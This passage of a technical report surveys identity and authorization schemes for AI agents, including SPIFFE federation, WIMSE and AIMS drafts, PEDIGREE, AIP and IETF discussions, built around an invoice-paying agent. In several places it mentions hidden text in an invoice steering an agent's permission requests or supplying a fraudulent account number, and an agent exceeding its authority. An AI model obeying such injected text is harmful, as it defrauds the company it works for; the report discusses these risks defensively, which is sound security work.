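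The owner also signs when the server issues the credential, not when the agent makes a payment. Ana's signature from 9:00 would accompany a payment at 9:30, whether or not she had requested that payment. Ni and Liu allow the owner to be an automatic policy engine, so no person may have approved anything. They leave open whether the agent should inherit its owner's permissions. The credential is therefore better at showing who is responsible for an agent than who requested a particular action.

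### PEDIGREE and shared credentials

*PEDIGREE* (Rampalli, 2026) starts from a different problem, which is that sub-agents may share their orchestrator's credentials. If an orchestrator creates one sub-agent to book flights and another to file expenses, and both use its credentials, the two are hard to tell apart and each has more authority than it needs.

PEDIGREE gives each sub-agent its own key and a token signed by its parent. A person's consent starts the chain, and every token lists the IDs of the tokens above it. A child token can't have more scopes than its parent or outlive it. It also contains a policy, called a mandate, that must be at least as strict as the parent's. For a child's mandate *M*c and a parent's mandate *M*p, this means that for every action *a* and resource *r*:

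if *M*c permits (*a*, *r*), then *M*p permits (*a*, *r*)

Before signing, the parent agent has to show that the sub-agent's authority doesn't exceed its own, and the recipient checks this again. If the invoice agent's mandate allows payments up to €5,000, the agent could give a sub-agent a limit of €1,000 but not €10,000.

The recipient has to retrieve and verify every token in the chain, which should prevent an attacker from substituting a parent from another chain. The recipient then applies the ceiling, a separate policy that the operator sets for all agents. Both the mandate and the ceiling must allow an action. This protects against a compromised orchestrator, which could sign broad mandates for its sub-agents but couldn't raise the operator's ceiling.

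According to the minutes of IETF 126, after a question about how sub-agents could share a key-bound credential at all, a participant named Aaron objected that OAuth already has ways to prevent such sharing.

The objection is strong when the sub-agent runs separately. If invoice-reader has its own pod and SPIFFE ID, it can't use the invoice agent's key, and RFC 8693 can already record both names. When both agents run in one process, they can share a key. PEDIGREE would give each sub-agent its own key, but the same process would hold all of them, so an intruder in the process could sign as any sub-agent. PEDIGREE would still improve the log as long as the program behaved correctly.

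PEDIGREE adds a way for an orchestrator to narrow a sub-agent's authority without contacting an authorization server. The April 2026 version is not ready to use because one verification step compares the names of parent agents with a list of token IDs. A recipient that followed the text exactly would reject valid chains. That version expires on 27 October 2026.

### AIP and its measurements

Prakash (2026), in *AIP*, the Agent Identity Protocol, also lets agents delegate without a central server, but keeps the whole chain in one token. The token consists of signed blocks, and an agent can add a block but can't alter or remove earlier ones. For the invoice lookup, the chain might be:

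```
Block 0  signed by example.com's system for Ana
         scope: payments.create, payments.read   max depth: 3
Block 1  signed by the invoice agent
         delegate: sub-agent's public key
         scope: payments.read
         purpose: check whether invoice 88-1043 has been paid
Block 2  signed by the sub-agent
         status: completed   result: hash of the answer
```

The payments tool would receive the first two blocks and check their signatures and permissions. A later block can't widen an earlier one's scope. The final block is optional and records what the sub-agent says it did, so it can show who made the statement but not that the statement is true.

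Prakash built AIP in Python and Rust. In an experiment with an orchestrator and one specialist agent, both using Gemini 2.5 Flash, creating, delegating and verifying the tokens took 2.35 milliseconds on average, or 0.086% of the task's total time of about 2,749 milliseconds. Each delegation added 340 to 380 bytes to the token, and checking a chain of five delegations took less than a millisecond.

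These figures come from one machine, and the experiment with Gemini had only ten runs, but the cryptography probably takes little time compared with the model. The delegation step took about half a millisecond, while a sub-agent with a new SPIRE registration entry waits about five seconds on average. AIP is faster partly because it doesn't attest the process that will use the sub-agent's key. The orchestrator generates the key and gives it to the sub-agent.

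Prakash also reports a security test in which AIP rejected six kinds of attack, such as using an expired token or adding a forbidden tool, 100 times each. Repeating a signature check should give the same result, so the 600 rejections are not much stronger evidence than six. Ordinary signed JWTs stopped four of the six attacks. The other two, delegating too many times and leaving the purpose blank, break rules that AIP introduces.

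The comparison did not include a real OAuth system. OAuth token exchange can record the original chain in nested act claims, which Prakash overlooks in arguing that it leaves no such record. A fairer criticism would be that the act claim is optional and that services can't use its earlier actors in access decisions.

AIP tokens can also include a budget, but it does not go down as the agent spends. An agent with a €1,000 budget could make ten payments of €900 unless the payments tool kept its own total. Prakash relies on tokens expiring in less than an hour rather than on revoking them, and neither implementation enforces a revocation list.

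### After Ana has logged off

Ana may ask the invoice agent on Friday to make payments on Monday. By then her access token will have expired, and there may be nobody to approve a new one. The policy engine in Red Hat's demonstration would refuse the payments because it denies any request without a user in the chain.

When an OAuth access token expires, a program usually gets a new one with a refresh token, a longer-lived credential. OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange (Jones et al.) allows an authorization server to issue a refresh token during token exchange when the program needs access after the user has left. But the invoice agent would then have to store a secret that could be valid for weeks, which workload identity was meant to avoid. Example.com can reduce the risk by requiring the agent to authenticate with its SVID whenever it uses the refresh token.

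Refresh tokens are more dangerous across companies, so Schwenkschuster and colleagues advise the second company's server not to issue them. If the accounting service gave the invoice agent a refresh token, the agent could keep getting access after example.com had withdrawn Ana's access. When an access token expires, the agent can present its original grant again if the grant is still valid and the accounting service allows reuse. Otherwise, it can request a new grant from example.com's server, which can then check whether Ana still works there. The agent can still use a refresh token from example.com's own server to request the new grant.

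Tulshibagwale and colleagues ban refresh tokens for transaction tokens and handle scheduled work differently. On Monday, the invoice agent would authenticate to the transaction token service and request a token with Ana as the subject. It could support the request with a JWT it signed itself, or even an unsigned statement containing Ana's name. The service must decide whether the agent may make such a request.

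This avoids storing a secret, but the request contains no proof that Ana asked for anything. If the policy let the invoice agent request tokens for any employee, an intruder who controlled the agent could request one for the finance director. Example.com could require the agent to cite a record that the company's scheduling system made while Ana was logged in. The token service could then check the user, task and date against that record.

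At IETF 126, Paul Carlton (probably the Carleton who later published the Workload Authorization Grant) proposed Persistent Workload Delegation, which would let a workload keep using a person's data at another organization without a refresh token. The reason seems to be that one OAuth client may run many workloads, and managing a refresh token for each would be awkward. When Arndt Schwenkschuster asked about transaction tokens, Carlton replied that they mostly work within one trust domain, while this proposal crosses several.

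Several participants thought the work belonged elsewhere, according to the IETF's minutes. Hannes suggested the OAuth group, and Carlton agreed to take the discussion there. Aaron said that if the problem was only the refresh token, it was an OAuth problem, and asked what made it specific to workloads. George thought User-Managed Access, an existing extension of OAuth, might already cover giving a workload permission in advance. Brian Campbell recommended building on identity chaining.

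Aaron's distinction is useful. OAuth handles how long Ana's permission lasts and how she can withdraw it, whether the program is an AI agent or a calendar app. Workload identity matters when the permission has to stay with one workload. If Ana's permission for Monday's payments is tied to the invoice agent's SPIFFE ID, a replica that starts on Sunday night can use it without anyone copying a secret to it, but the travel agent can't use it.

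## Identifying agents run by another organisation

Suppose one of example.com's suppliers runs an AI billing agent that follows up on late payments. The agent calls example.com's payments tool to find out when example.com will pay invoice 88-1043. It presents a valid certificate with the name spiffe://supplier.example/billing-agent, signed by the supplier's SPIRE server. The payments tool can read that name but can't check the signature, because it has keys only for example.com's trust domain.

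### Exchanging keys between two trust domains

SPIFFE federation gives the workloads in one trust domain the trust bundle of another. SPIFFE's *Deploying a Federated SPIRE Architecture* demonstrates this with a stockbroker and a stock market. For example.com and its supplier, the process would be:

1. Each company's SPIRE server publishes its trust bundle at a web address, called a bundle endpoint.
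2. An administrator at each company enters the other's trust domain name, the address of its bundle endpoint and the method for authenticating that endpoint.
3. Each server downloads the other's bundle and keeps checking for new keys, usually every few minutes.
4. Each administrator adds the other trust domain to the registration entries of the workloads that need it. Node agents then deliver the foreign bundle to those workloads along with their SVIDs.
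5. The billing agent connects to the payments tool over mutual TLS. The tool verifies the certificate with the supplier's keys and then decides what that SPIFFE ID may do.

The settings at example.com might look like this:

```
SPIRE server
  trust domain    : supplier.example
  bundle endpoint : https://spire.supplier.example/bundle.json
  profile         : https_web

Payments tool's registration entry
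  SPIFFE ID       : spiffe://example.com/ns/finance/sa/payments
  Selector        : k8s:ns:finance
  Selector        : k8s:sa:payments
  FederatesWith   : spiffe://supplier.example
```

With the https_web profile, the supplier's endpoint presents an ordinary website certificate, which example.com's server can check straight away. The alternative, https_spiffe, uses an SVID and so avoids relying on public certificate authorities. But example.com can't verify that SVID until it has the supplier's bundle, so someone has to deliver the first copy by hand.

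Each relationship works in one direction. If only example.com has the other's bundle, the payments tool can verify the billing agent, but not vice versa. Mutual TLS needs a relationship in each direction.

The payments tool must also keep the two bundles separate. The supplier controls its own signing keys, so it could sign a certificate for spiffe://example.com/ns/finance/sa/invoice-agent. If the tool checked every certificate against the keys in both bundles, the supplier could make payments as the invoice agent. SPIFFE's federation standard therefore forbids merging bundles. The tool must check each certificate using only the keys for the trust domain in the caller's name, whereas a browser checks every website against a single list of authorities.

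A bundle doesn't contain the name of its trust domain, so the administrator has to enter it. Guessing the name from the web address would be dangerous. If the supplier published its bundle on a hosting company's site, at host.example/supplier/bundle.json, software that took the name from the address would store the supplier's keys under host.example. The supplier could then impersonate the hosting company's workloads.

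Either company can end the relationship on its own. To do so, example.com's administrator deletes the supplier's bundle and stops downloading it. Once the payments tool has also dropped its copy, it can no longer verify the billing agent.

### What the supplier's credential shows

After these checks, example.com knows that the supplier's authority issued a certificate for the name billing-agent and that the caller holds the matching private key. It doesn't know how the supplier decided which program should get the name. The supplier may have attested the machine with a security chip and checked the exact program file, or it may have written a registration entry that gives the name to every pod in a namespace. The payments tool would receive the same kind of certificate in either case.

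The certificate also doesn't show how well the supplier built the billing agent, or whether the supplier tested it against prompt injection.

Federation works better between two parts of one company, such as its test and live systems, because administrators can agree on naming rules and inspect each other's security. According to the SPIFFE standard, coordination between companies is generally limited to the data that federation exchanges. A contract could require the supplier to use particular checks, and hardware evidence could confirm some of them, but the SVID contains neither the contract terms nor the evidence.

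Segat objects that SPIRE federation trusts an entire domain. Federation does let the payments tool authenticate every workload the supplier names, but the tool needn't authorize them all. It could accept only spiffe://supplier.example/billing-agent and let that agent look up only that supplier's invoices. If the supplier gave the name to the wrong program, that program could find out when example.com planned to pay the supplier, which is fairly harmless. The mistake would be far more serious if the name allowed its holder to change a bank account number.

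The company that checks the credential doesn't have to run SPIRE. A small accounting service could download example.com's bundle directly and use it to verify the invoice agent. The service could identify itself to the agent with an ordinary website certificate.

### Counting the agreements

If every organization in a group of *n* federates with every other, each has *n* − 1 partners. Multiplying the two counts each pair twice, so the number of agreements is

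*n*(*n* − 1) / 2

If each pair of organisations needs its own agreement, 10 organisations need 45 agreements and 100 organisations need 4,950. Each agreement requires a relationship in each direction, so administrators at the 100 organisations would have to configure 9,900 bundle endpoints. Adding one more organisation would require another 100 agreements.

Few real groups are that closely connected. If example.com has 200 suppliers that never deal with one another, 200 agreements are enough. AI agents could increase the number because they may choose a service during a task. Segat argues that an agent with an open-ended goal can't always anticipate which tools it will need, so nobody can configure all the relationships in advance.

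Joining a shared network reduces the work for some purposes. AGNTCY, a project that runs a directory of AI agents, has a public network that organizations can federate with and supports both of SPIFFE's methods for exchanging bundles, according to its *Federation Bundle Profiles*. One agreement lets a company and the directory authenticate each other. But trust in SPIFFE federation isn't transitive, so two companies that have joined still can't verify each other's agents unless they also get each other's keys.

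### Finding a stranger's keys

Schwenkschuster and Rosomakho's *WIMSE Trust Domain Discovery* (2026) proposes a way to get those keys without any earlier arrangement. The slides for their IETF 126 talk of the same title show a request from wimse://bob/client reaching a server that has no keys for Bob.

Their answer is to make the trust domain a real internet domain and publish the keys at a predictable address there. When the billing agent presents its credential, the payments tool would:

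1. Take the name supplier.example from the credential and check that it is a valid domain name.
2. Download a short document from https://supplier.example/.well-known/wimse-trust-domain, and check the website's certificate against that name.
3. Check that the document gives exactly the same trust domain.
4. Download the trust bundle from the address in the document.
5. Use those keys to verify the credential.

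In this method, the workload's name determines the address of the keys, so the sender can't choose where they come from, as it could with the method that the WIMSE credentials draft dropped in October. If an attacker forges a credential in the billing agent's name, the payments tool fetches the supplier's real keys and the forgery fails.

But an attacker can, without forging anything, register supplier-billing.example, publish keys there and create an AI agent with a valid credential. Discovery succeeds and every signature is correct. The draft's section "Discovery Is Not Trust" explains that discovery only shows who controls a domain. The recipient decides whether to accept that domain's workloads, and for what.

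The payments tool could use a list of approved trust domains. Somebody at example.com would still have to approve each supplier, but wouldn't have to configure an endpoint or exchange files. In the group of 100, each organization would publish its keys once, so 100 published bundles would replace 9,900 configured endpoints. But when money is involved, deciding whom to trust probably takes longer than this setup.

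An approved name can also change hands. If the supplier forgets to renew supplier.example, a stranger can register the domain, publish new keys and impersonate every workload the supplier had, because the name is still on example.com's list. Schwenkschuster and Rosomakho suggest flagging a bundle that replaces all the previous keys at once. This would catch a careless attacker, but it might also flag an honest supplier recovering from a break-in. Keys configured by an administrator always take precedence over discovered ones, so example.com could keep using ordinary federation with its most important partners.

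Discovery also lets outsiders make the payments tool send web requests, since anyone can present a credential with an invented trust domain. The draft recommends that the tool limit how often it sends these requests and remember failures.

The proposal is an individual draft from July 2026. According to the IETF's minutes, a participant named Hannes asked what a relationship between domains would mean for authorization. The minutes record no answer.

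### Web Bot Auth

At the same meeting, Jonathan Hoyland asked whether discovery was the same problem Web Bot Auth was working on, and Schwenkschuster said yes. Web Bot Auth is another IETF working group, which develops ways for crawlers and other automated programs to identify themselves to websites. Its charter includes AI agents that read or use websites for a person, which would cover reading a supplier's public price list. According to the IETF's announcement, it excludes interfaces meant for programs, such as the payments tool.

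*HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic* (Meunier and Major, 2026) is the group's main protocol draft. Under this draft, the invoice agent would sign its request for the price list and include the web address where example.com publishes the agent's public key. The supplier's website would download the key and verify the signature, without needing any earlier dealings with example.com. The address serves as the agent's identifier, so the website can recognize the agent on later visits.

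Like discovery, the draft separates identity from trust. A valid signature doesn't show who operates an AI agent, whether the agent is harmless or whether the website should allow the request. An operator with a bad reputation can also abandon one address and start again at another.

The WIMSE drafts use the same underlying signature standard but protect more of the request:

| | WIMSE HTTP signatures | Web Bot Auth |
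|---|---|---|
| Main use | Calls between workloads | Visits to websites meant for people |
| Sender's identifier | A name in a token signed by its issuer | The web address where its keys are published |
| Keys before the first request | Configured by an administrator | Not needed |
| What the signature must cover | Method, path, query, body and token | The website's host name and the address of the keys |

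The lighter signature suits a crawler that reads thousands of pages. But if it covers only the required parts of a request, anyone who captures it can attach it to a different request to the same website until it expires, and the draft recommends a limit of 24 hours. That risk would be unacceptable for a payment. Meunier and Major let senders sign more of the request, including the body, but don't require it.

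At IETF 126, Yaron Sheffer told another participant that the WIMSE signature work was not aligned with Web Bot Auth. An invoice agent that both read websites and called outside tools might therefore need two kinds of signature. The two groups could more easily share a way to publish keys, since both designs already put keys at a predictable address on the owner's domain.

### How many public APIs are ready

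API Evangelist's *WIMSE* page gives a rough indication of how far this kind of authentication has spread. In August 2026, the site, which tracks public APIs, scanned its catalogue and found thirteen providers that declared mutual TLS in an OpenAPI file, a standard machine-readable description of an API.

This count is a weak measure of workload identity. A provider may support mutual TLS without declaring it, and one that declares it may accept only certificates it issued itself, which are unrelated to SPIFFE. The page doesn't give the number of providers scanned, so a percentage can't be calculated. According to the page, workload identity is mostly found inside companies' private networks, which the catalogue doesn't cover. The count still suggests that an AI agent with a SPIFFE certificate would find few public APIs that advertise a way to use it.

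### A shared register of members

Organizations could join a group with common rules instead of making agreements in pairs. The existing OpenID Federation standard does this with a trust anchor, an authority that all members recognize. The anchor vouches for intermediate bodies, which vouch for individual members. Segat cites the standard's use in Italy's digital identity wallet and in Brazilian open banking. A hundred companies under one anchor would need 100 memberships instead of 4,950 pairwise agreements.

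Segat rejects OpenID Federation for AI agents because both sides must join in advance and recognize the same anchor. The proposed alternative extends SPIRE in three ways:

- A shared ledger, which no member can change alone, would record the members' keys and the decisions to admit or remove them.
- Remote attestation would let example.com check hardware evidence about the billing agent itself. The members would decide together which verifiers to accept.
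- Token exchange would let example.com turn the billing agent's SVID into a token of its own, with limited permissions.

Remote attestation is the most useful of these for the payments tool, because it addresses a gap in the supplier's SVID, which doesn't show what the supplier checked. It is also the hardest to build. Segat calls it "perhaps the most arduous task" and presents a design without an implementation or test results. The choice of ledger and the rules for changing it are still undecided.

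The ledger wouldn't remove the need for advance registration either. An outside company could use the register without becoming a member, but at least one of the two companies would still have to enrol. A trade association could give example.com and its suppliers much of the same benefit by keeping an ordinary list of members and keys. A ledger is worth the extra trouble mainly when the members don't trust any single body to keep that list.

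### Rented and marketplace agents

The billing agent is a fairly easy case because the supplier builds it, runs it and has its own trust domain. Suppose example.com replaces the invoice agent with one rented through a marketplace. The rented agent makes example.com's payments but runs on a vendor's machines.

Sheffer objected on the IETF's mailing list that a company in this situation may be unable to attest a rented agent or provision its credentials. With SPIRE, doing either would require running example.com's node agent on the vendor's machine, which few vendors would allow. Sheffer asked for the draft by Kasselman and colleagues to acknowledge this limitation and explain what it offers in such cases.

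Writing for the OpenID Foundation, South similarly argues that SPIFFE "fundamentally relies on knowledge and control" of the infrastructure, while an AI agent needs an identity that outsiders can verify without seeing where it runs. South is right that attestation depends on this knowledge and control, but underrates federation, which lets the payments tool verify the supplier's agent without seeing any of the supplier's machines. Federation doesn't, however, let example.com repeat the supplier's checks.

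If the vendor sells the agent as a container image, example.com can run it in its own cluster, which removes much of the problem. SPIRE can attest the image and issue the agent's credentials, and example.com can withdraw them. example.com may not know how the vendor built the agent, but that is also true of most software a company buys.

If the agent has to stay with the vendor, the vendor or the marketplace can vouch for it, as in Carleton's proposal for platform-signed grants. Its name might be spiffe://vendor.example/customers/example-com/invoice-agent. The payments tool would have to match that whole name, because the vendor has other customers. Example.com would also rely on the vendor to stop using the name when the contract ended, although it could itself block the name. South lists commercial systems for managing agent identities, such as Microsoft's Entra Agent ID, but finds that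 they don't yet work well together. A company that rented agents from five vendors might have to deal with five systems.

Prakash argues that SPIFFE needs too much dedicated infrastructure for short-lived AI agents. AIP would let the vendor publish a long-lived agent's keys under the vendor's domain, with a name such as aip:web:vendor.example/invoice-agent. That is easier to set up, but the name still only shows that whoever controls the vendor's domain vouches for the agent.

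In reply to Sheffer, Songbo Bu suggested that a separate key-holding component would also help with third-party agents. Example.com could run payment-signer in its own cluster, where SPIRE can attest it, and let the rented agent send it payment requests. Example.com then wouldn't rely on the vendor for the most important step, and anyone who stole the rented agent's credential still couldn't choose which account received the money. This looks like the best arrangement for an agent that example.com can't inspect, though the vendor's machines would still have to read the invoices.

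## The IETF's combined model for agent identity and its alternatives

To implement this, example.com would have to choose among SPIFFE, the WIMSE drafts and half a dozen OAuth specifications, then make its choices work together. The Agent Identity Management System (AIMS) is a model for doing that. It isn't a product, and it defines no new protocol because, according to Lombardo, one of its authors, the necessary standards already exist but still need to be put together.

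### The layers of AIMS

Kasselman and colleagues arrange the parts as a stack in which each layer relies on those below it. Policy and compliance apply to every layer. From the bottom up, the model looks like this:

| Layer | What it gives the invoice agent | Standards | State |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identifier | A stable name | SPIFFE ID or another WIMSE identifier | SPIFFE IDs in wide use, WIMSE identifier still a draft |
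| Credentials | Proof of the name | SVIDs, Workload Identity Certificate, Workload Identity Token (WIT) | X.509 and JWT SVIDs in use, WIMSE credentials still a draft |
| Provisioning | Delivery and renewal of credentials | SPIFFE or the platform's own method | In use |
| Authentication | A way to show a tool or model who is calling | Mutual TLS, Workload Proof Token (WPT), HTTP signatures | Mutual TLS in use, all three WIMSE specifications still drafts |
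| Authorization | Permission to act for itself or for Ana | OAuth, token exchange, identity chaining, transaction tokens | First two published, identity chaining approved, transaction tokens still a draft |
| Monitoring | Logs, and warnings that can end access | Shared Signals and two related profiles | Published |
| Policy | Rules for all the layers | None | Out of scope |
| Compliance | Checks against the rules | None | Out of scope |

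Example.com could build a basic version today from SPIFFE IDs, X509-SVIDs, mutual TLS, OAuth and Shared Signals. The unfinished parts matter mainly when a proxy terminates the TLS connection or when several services have to pass along Ana's identity.

The parts also have to stay compatible as they change. For example, the July 2026 version of the AIMS draft describes a separate WPT header that the WPT draft dropped a month later.

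### From a task to a permission

The AIMS draft calls Ana's request a mission. Before the invoice agent can ask for access, something has to turn "pay this month's suppliers" into a list of permissions. Kasselman and colleagues expect a planning step to do this but leave the method out of scope. If the model plans after reading an invoice, text hidden in the invoice could influence which permissions the agent requests, so the authorization server still needs its own limits.

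To get Ana's permission, the invoice agent sends her browser to the authorization server, where she logs in and approves access. The server returns a code through the browser, and the agent exchanges the code for an access token, authenticating with its workload credential instead of a stored client secret. The token identifies the agent in its client_id claim and Ana in its sub claim.

That works for one agent, but client_id can't also identify a second. If the invoice agent starts a sub-agent, example.com needs something like the nested act claims in OAuth token exchange to record both. Stride and Richer report that at a WIMSE meeting on 3 June 2026, a participant named Flemming asked the authors to cover chains of agents, and Paul Carleton asked for specific examples of delegation. The July version describes a call from one agent to another in two sentences and leaves the choice of token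 to the operator.

Some actions may need Ana's approval partway through. For these, the draft suggests Client-Initiated Backchannel Authentication (CIBA), an OpenID standard. The invoice agent asks the authorization server for access, the server sends a notification to Ana's phone, and she approves or refuses. The draft doesn't let the agent treat a click in its own chat window as authorization, which makes sense because a compromised agent could fake the click.

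CIBA starts when the agent asks for approval. It has no obvious way to start if the payments tool is the first to flag a payment as unusual, and this needs more work, according to the draft. In a June review on the IETF's mailing list, Yaron Sheffer objected that CIBA assumes the approval goes to a separate device. Ana, for example, may already be using the agent on her phone. The threat is also different, because the main danger is the agent exceeding its authority, while ordinary two-factor login guards against an outsider. For the €900 payment, approval would help only if the notification showed the new account number and Ana checked it against something other than the invoice.

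The draft also covers tools that the agent has never used. Suppose the invoice agent needs a tax service:

1. It downloads a description of the service, which identifies the authorization server that protects it.
2. It downloads that server's own description, which lists where to request tokens and how to authenticate.
3. It identifies itself to the server with a web address as its client_id. The server can download the agent's details from that address, so nobody has to register the agent first.

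The third step gives the agent a second identifier. Its WIMSE identifier might be `spiffe://example.com/ns/finance/sa/invoice-agent`, while its `client_id` is a web address. A service that receives both has to find out whether they belong to the same agent, and the draft doesn't explain how.

### Cutting off access before a credential expires

SPIFFE credentials normally stay valid until they expire, even if an administrator discovers that one was stolen. The monitoring layer of AIMS can end access sooner by using the OpenID Foundation's Shared Signals Framework, a standard way for systems to send security warnings to subscribers. Two companion specifications define the warnings. The Continuous Access Evaluation Profile (CAEP) covers changes such as a revoked session, and Risk Incident Sharing and Coordination (RISC) covers account security, such as a disabled account.

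When a monitoring system at example.com detects suspicious payments by the invoice agent, it sends a warning to every subscriber. When the payments tool receives the warning, it closes the agent's sessions, discards any stored decision to allow access and checks its policy again before accepting another request. The draft requires recipients to enforce a revocation "without undue delay" but sets no time limit.

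The benefit depends on how much life the credential has left. If that is *r*, and detecting the problem and acting on the warning take *d* and *s*, misuse continues for

min(*r*, *d* + *s*)

Suppose a thief makes one payment every ten seconds with a stolen access token that has an hour left. Without a warning, the thief could make 360 payments. If detection takes three minutes and the warning takes another ten seconds to have an effect, the number falls to 19. For a token with five minutes left, it falls only from 30 to 19. Warnings are therefore most useful for longer-lived credentials.

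The warning also has to reach the systems that accept or issue the agent's credentials. Subscription is optional, so a service that hasn't subscribed will keep accepting the credential. If the payments tool discards one access token but the authorization server isn't notified, a compromised agent can request another. An administrator would also want SPIRE to stop renewing the agent's SVID.

Deciding what to block is also difficult because the draft doesn't specify how a warning should identify an AI agent. If the warning contained only the SPIFFE ID, the payments tool would block all ten replicas of the invoice agent because of one bad conversation. If it also included a session number, the tool could block only that conversation.

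After an incident, auditors depend on the logs. The draft requires tamper-evident records, and the minimum record for the €900 payment might look like this:

```
agent          : spiffe://example.com/ns/finance/sa/invoice-agent
on behalf of   : ana@example.com
resource       : payments tool
action         : create payment
decision       : allowed
time           : 09:00
transaction    : 5b1e77c2...
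posture        : passed
remediation    : none
```

Every entry in the audit log would be correct, and an auditor could see which agent made the payment and for whom, but not that hidden text in an invoice had supplied the account number. The draft calls more generally for enough information to reconstruct an agent's behaviour, but its minimum list of what to record doesn't include the documents the model read.

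### From individual draft to group document

The first AIMS draft appeared on 2 March 2026, after Ni and Liu of Huawei had proposed applying WIMSE to AI agents. IAMDevBox's *IETF AIMS* describes that draft as a 26-page document by four engineers from Defakto Security, Amazon Web Services, Zscaler and Ping Identity. Nick Steele of OpenAI and Aaron Parecki of Okta had joined them by June.

The June meeting was about whether WIMSE should take on the subject. Most of the recorded speakers were in favour. Charles Eckel, the area director, thought the work fitted the spirit of the group's charter, but he suggested clarifying the charter and asked the group to finish its existing drafts first. Flemming asked whether the work would rule out new protocols. Kasselman, a WIMSE chair as well as an author, replied that gaps in the draft could lead to new work, some of it in other groups.

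The group still hadn't asked its members about adopting the draft when it met in Vienna in July. The chairs' slides for IETF 126 gave the reason as "We're getting things out the door first!" Yaroslav Rosomakho presented the draft at the meeting and requested adoption. The minutes list several supporters. At least one, Nick of OpenAI, was a co-author, and another, Arndt Schwenkschuster, works at the same company as Kasselman. Two participants questioned how the draft defines an agent, and one of them opposed adoption at that stage. Justin Richer, the other chair, concluded that there was enough support to ask the group about adoption.

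According to the IETF's record, WIMSE had adopted the draft by Kasselman and colleagues by 9 September, and a group document, draft-ietf-wimse-aims, replaced it. Changes now need the group's rough consensus, so the six authors no longer decide the content alone. A group normally starts from the text it adopted, and the last version before adoption was from July.

That version addresses some of the points in Sheffer's review. It bars the model from accessing credentials and explains more precisely how SPIFFE's credential formats relate to WIMSE's. It still doesn't cover how authentication should work during a long stream of text or audio, which Sheffer had also asked about.

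IETF 127 followed in San Francisco from 14 to 20 November. Flanagan, who attended discussions in the OAuth and WIMSE groups, reported that identifying AI agents was a recurring theme. It also came up in Agent Use of Delegation and Interaction Traceability (AUDIT), a "birds of a feather" session, which the IETF uses to explore whether a problem needs a new group. If AUDIT becomes a group, its work could overlap with the delegation and logging parts of AIMS. Flanagan found little of the discussion particularly new, which supports the view behind AIMS that the underlying problems are old.

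### When WIMSE is enough without OAuth

At the June meeting, Sheffer supported the work but compared the draft to a "shopping list of standards". The draft described both WIMSE and OAuth without explaining when an operator needs one, the other or both. Kasselman replied that companies often have several authorization systems and that the draft should leave room for them, but agreed that it could be more specific. The July version still has no rule for choosing between WIMSE, OAuth or a combination of the two.

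As an alternative, the review suggests using WIMSE alone as the baseline for calls inside one trust domain where the agent isn't acting for anyone else. Operators would add OAuth only when a request has to convey delegation. This is simpler because the payments tool can verify the caller and authorize the call itself, without relying on a separate authorization server that might be slow or unavailable.

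Five calls from the running example show how well this division works:

| Call | Is WIMSE enough? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| The invoice agent lists overdue invoices every night | Yes | The payments tool can verify the name and look up its permissions |
| The invoice agent pays a supplier for Ana | No | The credential doesn't identify Ana |
| A supplier's billing agent asks about its own invoice | Yes, with SPIFFE federation | The payments tool has the supplier's keys |
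| The invoice agent calls a model at OpenAI | No | OpenAI requires its own access token |
| The invoice agent runs a read-only check at night | Not if it should be unable to pay | Its name also has permission to make payments |

Sheffer's division works for the first two calls. The next two cross a company boundary without any delegation, a case the division doesn't settle, and the right answer differs between them. The last call stays inside example.com and involves no user, but a read-only OAuth token would be safer than the agent's full permissions. Example.com could also run the check as a separate workload with its own SPIFFE ID, which would make OAuth unnecessary.

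A more accurate rule would be that WIMSE is enough when the recipient can verify the credential and the caller's name alone determines what it may do. If either condition fails, the request needs something more, though not always an access token. At IETF 126, Brian Campbell placed OAuth outside the trust domain and WIMSE inside it, with a transaction token carrying the user's details between internal services.

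Sheffer also asked whether the two credentials should have the same subject when an agent sends both. For Ana's payment they shouldn't:

```
Workload Identity Token
  sub       : spiffe://example.com/ns/finance/sa/invoice-agent

OAuth access token
  client_id : spiffe://example.com/ns/finance/sa/invoice-agent
  sub       : ana@example.com
```

The payments tool should compare the WIT's subject with the access token's client_id, just as it should compare the caller's name with the act claim in a delegated token. The July version requires services to use the names in the access token when deciding on access, but it doesn't require this comparison. If the client_id is a web address, the tool also needs a trustworthy record of which SPIFFE ID corresponds to it.

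The draft lets a service exchange an access token for a transaction token, and later exchange the transaction token for a new access token to call another service. Sheffer also objected that transaction tokens had no standard scope claim, so permissions could be lost or expanded during these exchanges. The August version of the transaction token format includes a scope, which removes part of the problem, but the authorization server still has to make sure that the second access token doesn't allow more than the first.

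### Retiring an agent

AIMS has a phase for issuing an agent's first credential and another for renewing it, but none for withdrawing it. In June, Sheffer asked for a deprovisioning phase, even if it only meant that renewal stops when the agent does. The July version of AIMS doesn't include one, but it argues that short-lived credentials provide an alternative to revocation, which partly addresses the request.

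Stopping renewal is enough to cut off an agent that has only an SVID. But AIMS also lets an agent exchange its SVID for access and refresh tokens, which can outlast the SVID.

A careful administrator would therefore do several things when example.com retires the invoice agent:

1. Stop its pods and delete its SPIRE registration entry.
2. Revoke any refresh tokens and scheduled permissions.
3. Delete its mapping at OpenAI and its entry in the payments tool's policy.
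4. Send a Shared Signals warning to services that may still have a valid token.
5. Keep a record of the name and the dates when it was in use.

The third step is easy to forget because nothing breaks if an old rule stays in place. But if a developer creates a different program a year later and runs it under the invoice-agent service account, a new registration entry would let SPIRE give it the old SPIFFE ID, and the forgotten rules would give it the old agent's access. The fifth step helps prevent this, and auditors also need the record. Sheffer asked how long a company should keep such names and in what registry, but the July version specifies neither.

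### Leaving policy out

Kasselman and colleagues exclude policy because it depends on each company's risks, regulations and existing systems. They ask only that operators keep versioned policies that people can review, and that every component interpret them consistently. They leave compliance to each company for similar reasons.

Sheffer accepts that policies differ but thinks the right test is whether two systems have to understand the same policy. Systems inside example.com usually don't. The payments tool can have its own rule about payments over €5,000, in any format its developers like.

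The objection is stronger when the invoice agent uses another company's accounting service. Example.com may want the agent to post entries of at most €5,000 there. An OAuth scope such as ledger.write doesn't express that limit unless the two companies agree on what it means. With 200 suppliers, example.com could need 200 such agreements. A standard format for a few common limits, such as amounts and expiry dates, would probably help more than a complete policy language, which few companies would adopt. A later version of AIMS could add this format without changing the rest of the model.

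The draft's status is also unsettled. Its header labels it informational, a category that doesn't set a standard, but the text contains many requirements in the capital letters that IETF standards use. Sheffer thought this suited neither a guide to best practice nor a standard. Kasselman had argued in June that the document fits WIMSE's commitment to publish best practices. The requirements are difficult for developers because some repeat other specifications, while others, such as giving each agent exactly one identifier, come from AIMS.

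### Two proposals called AAuth

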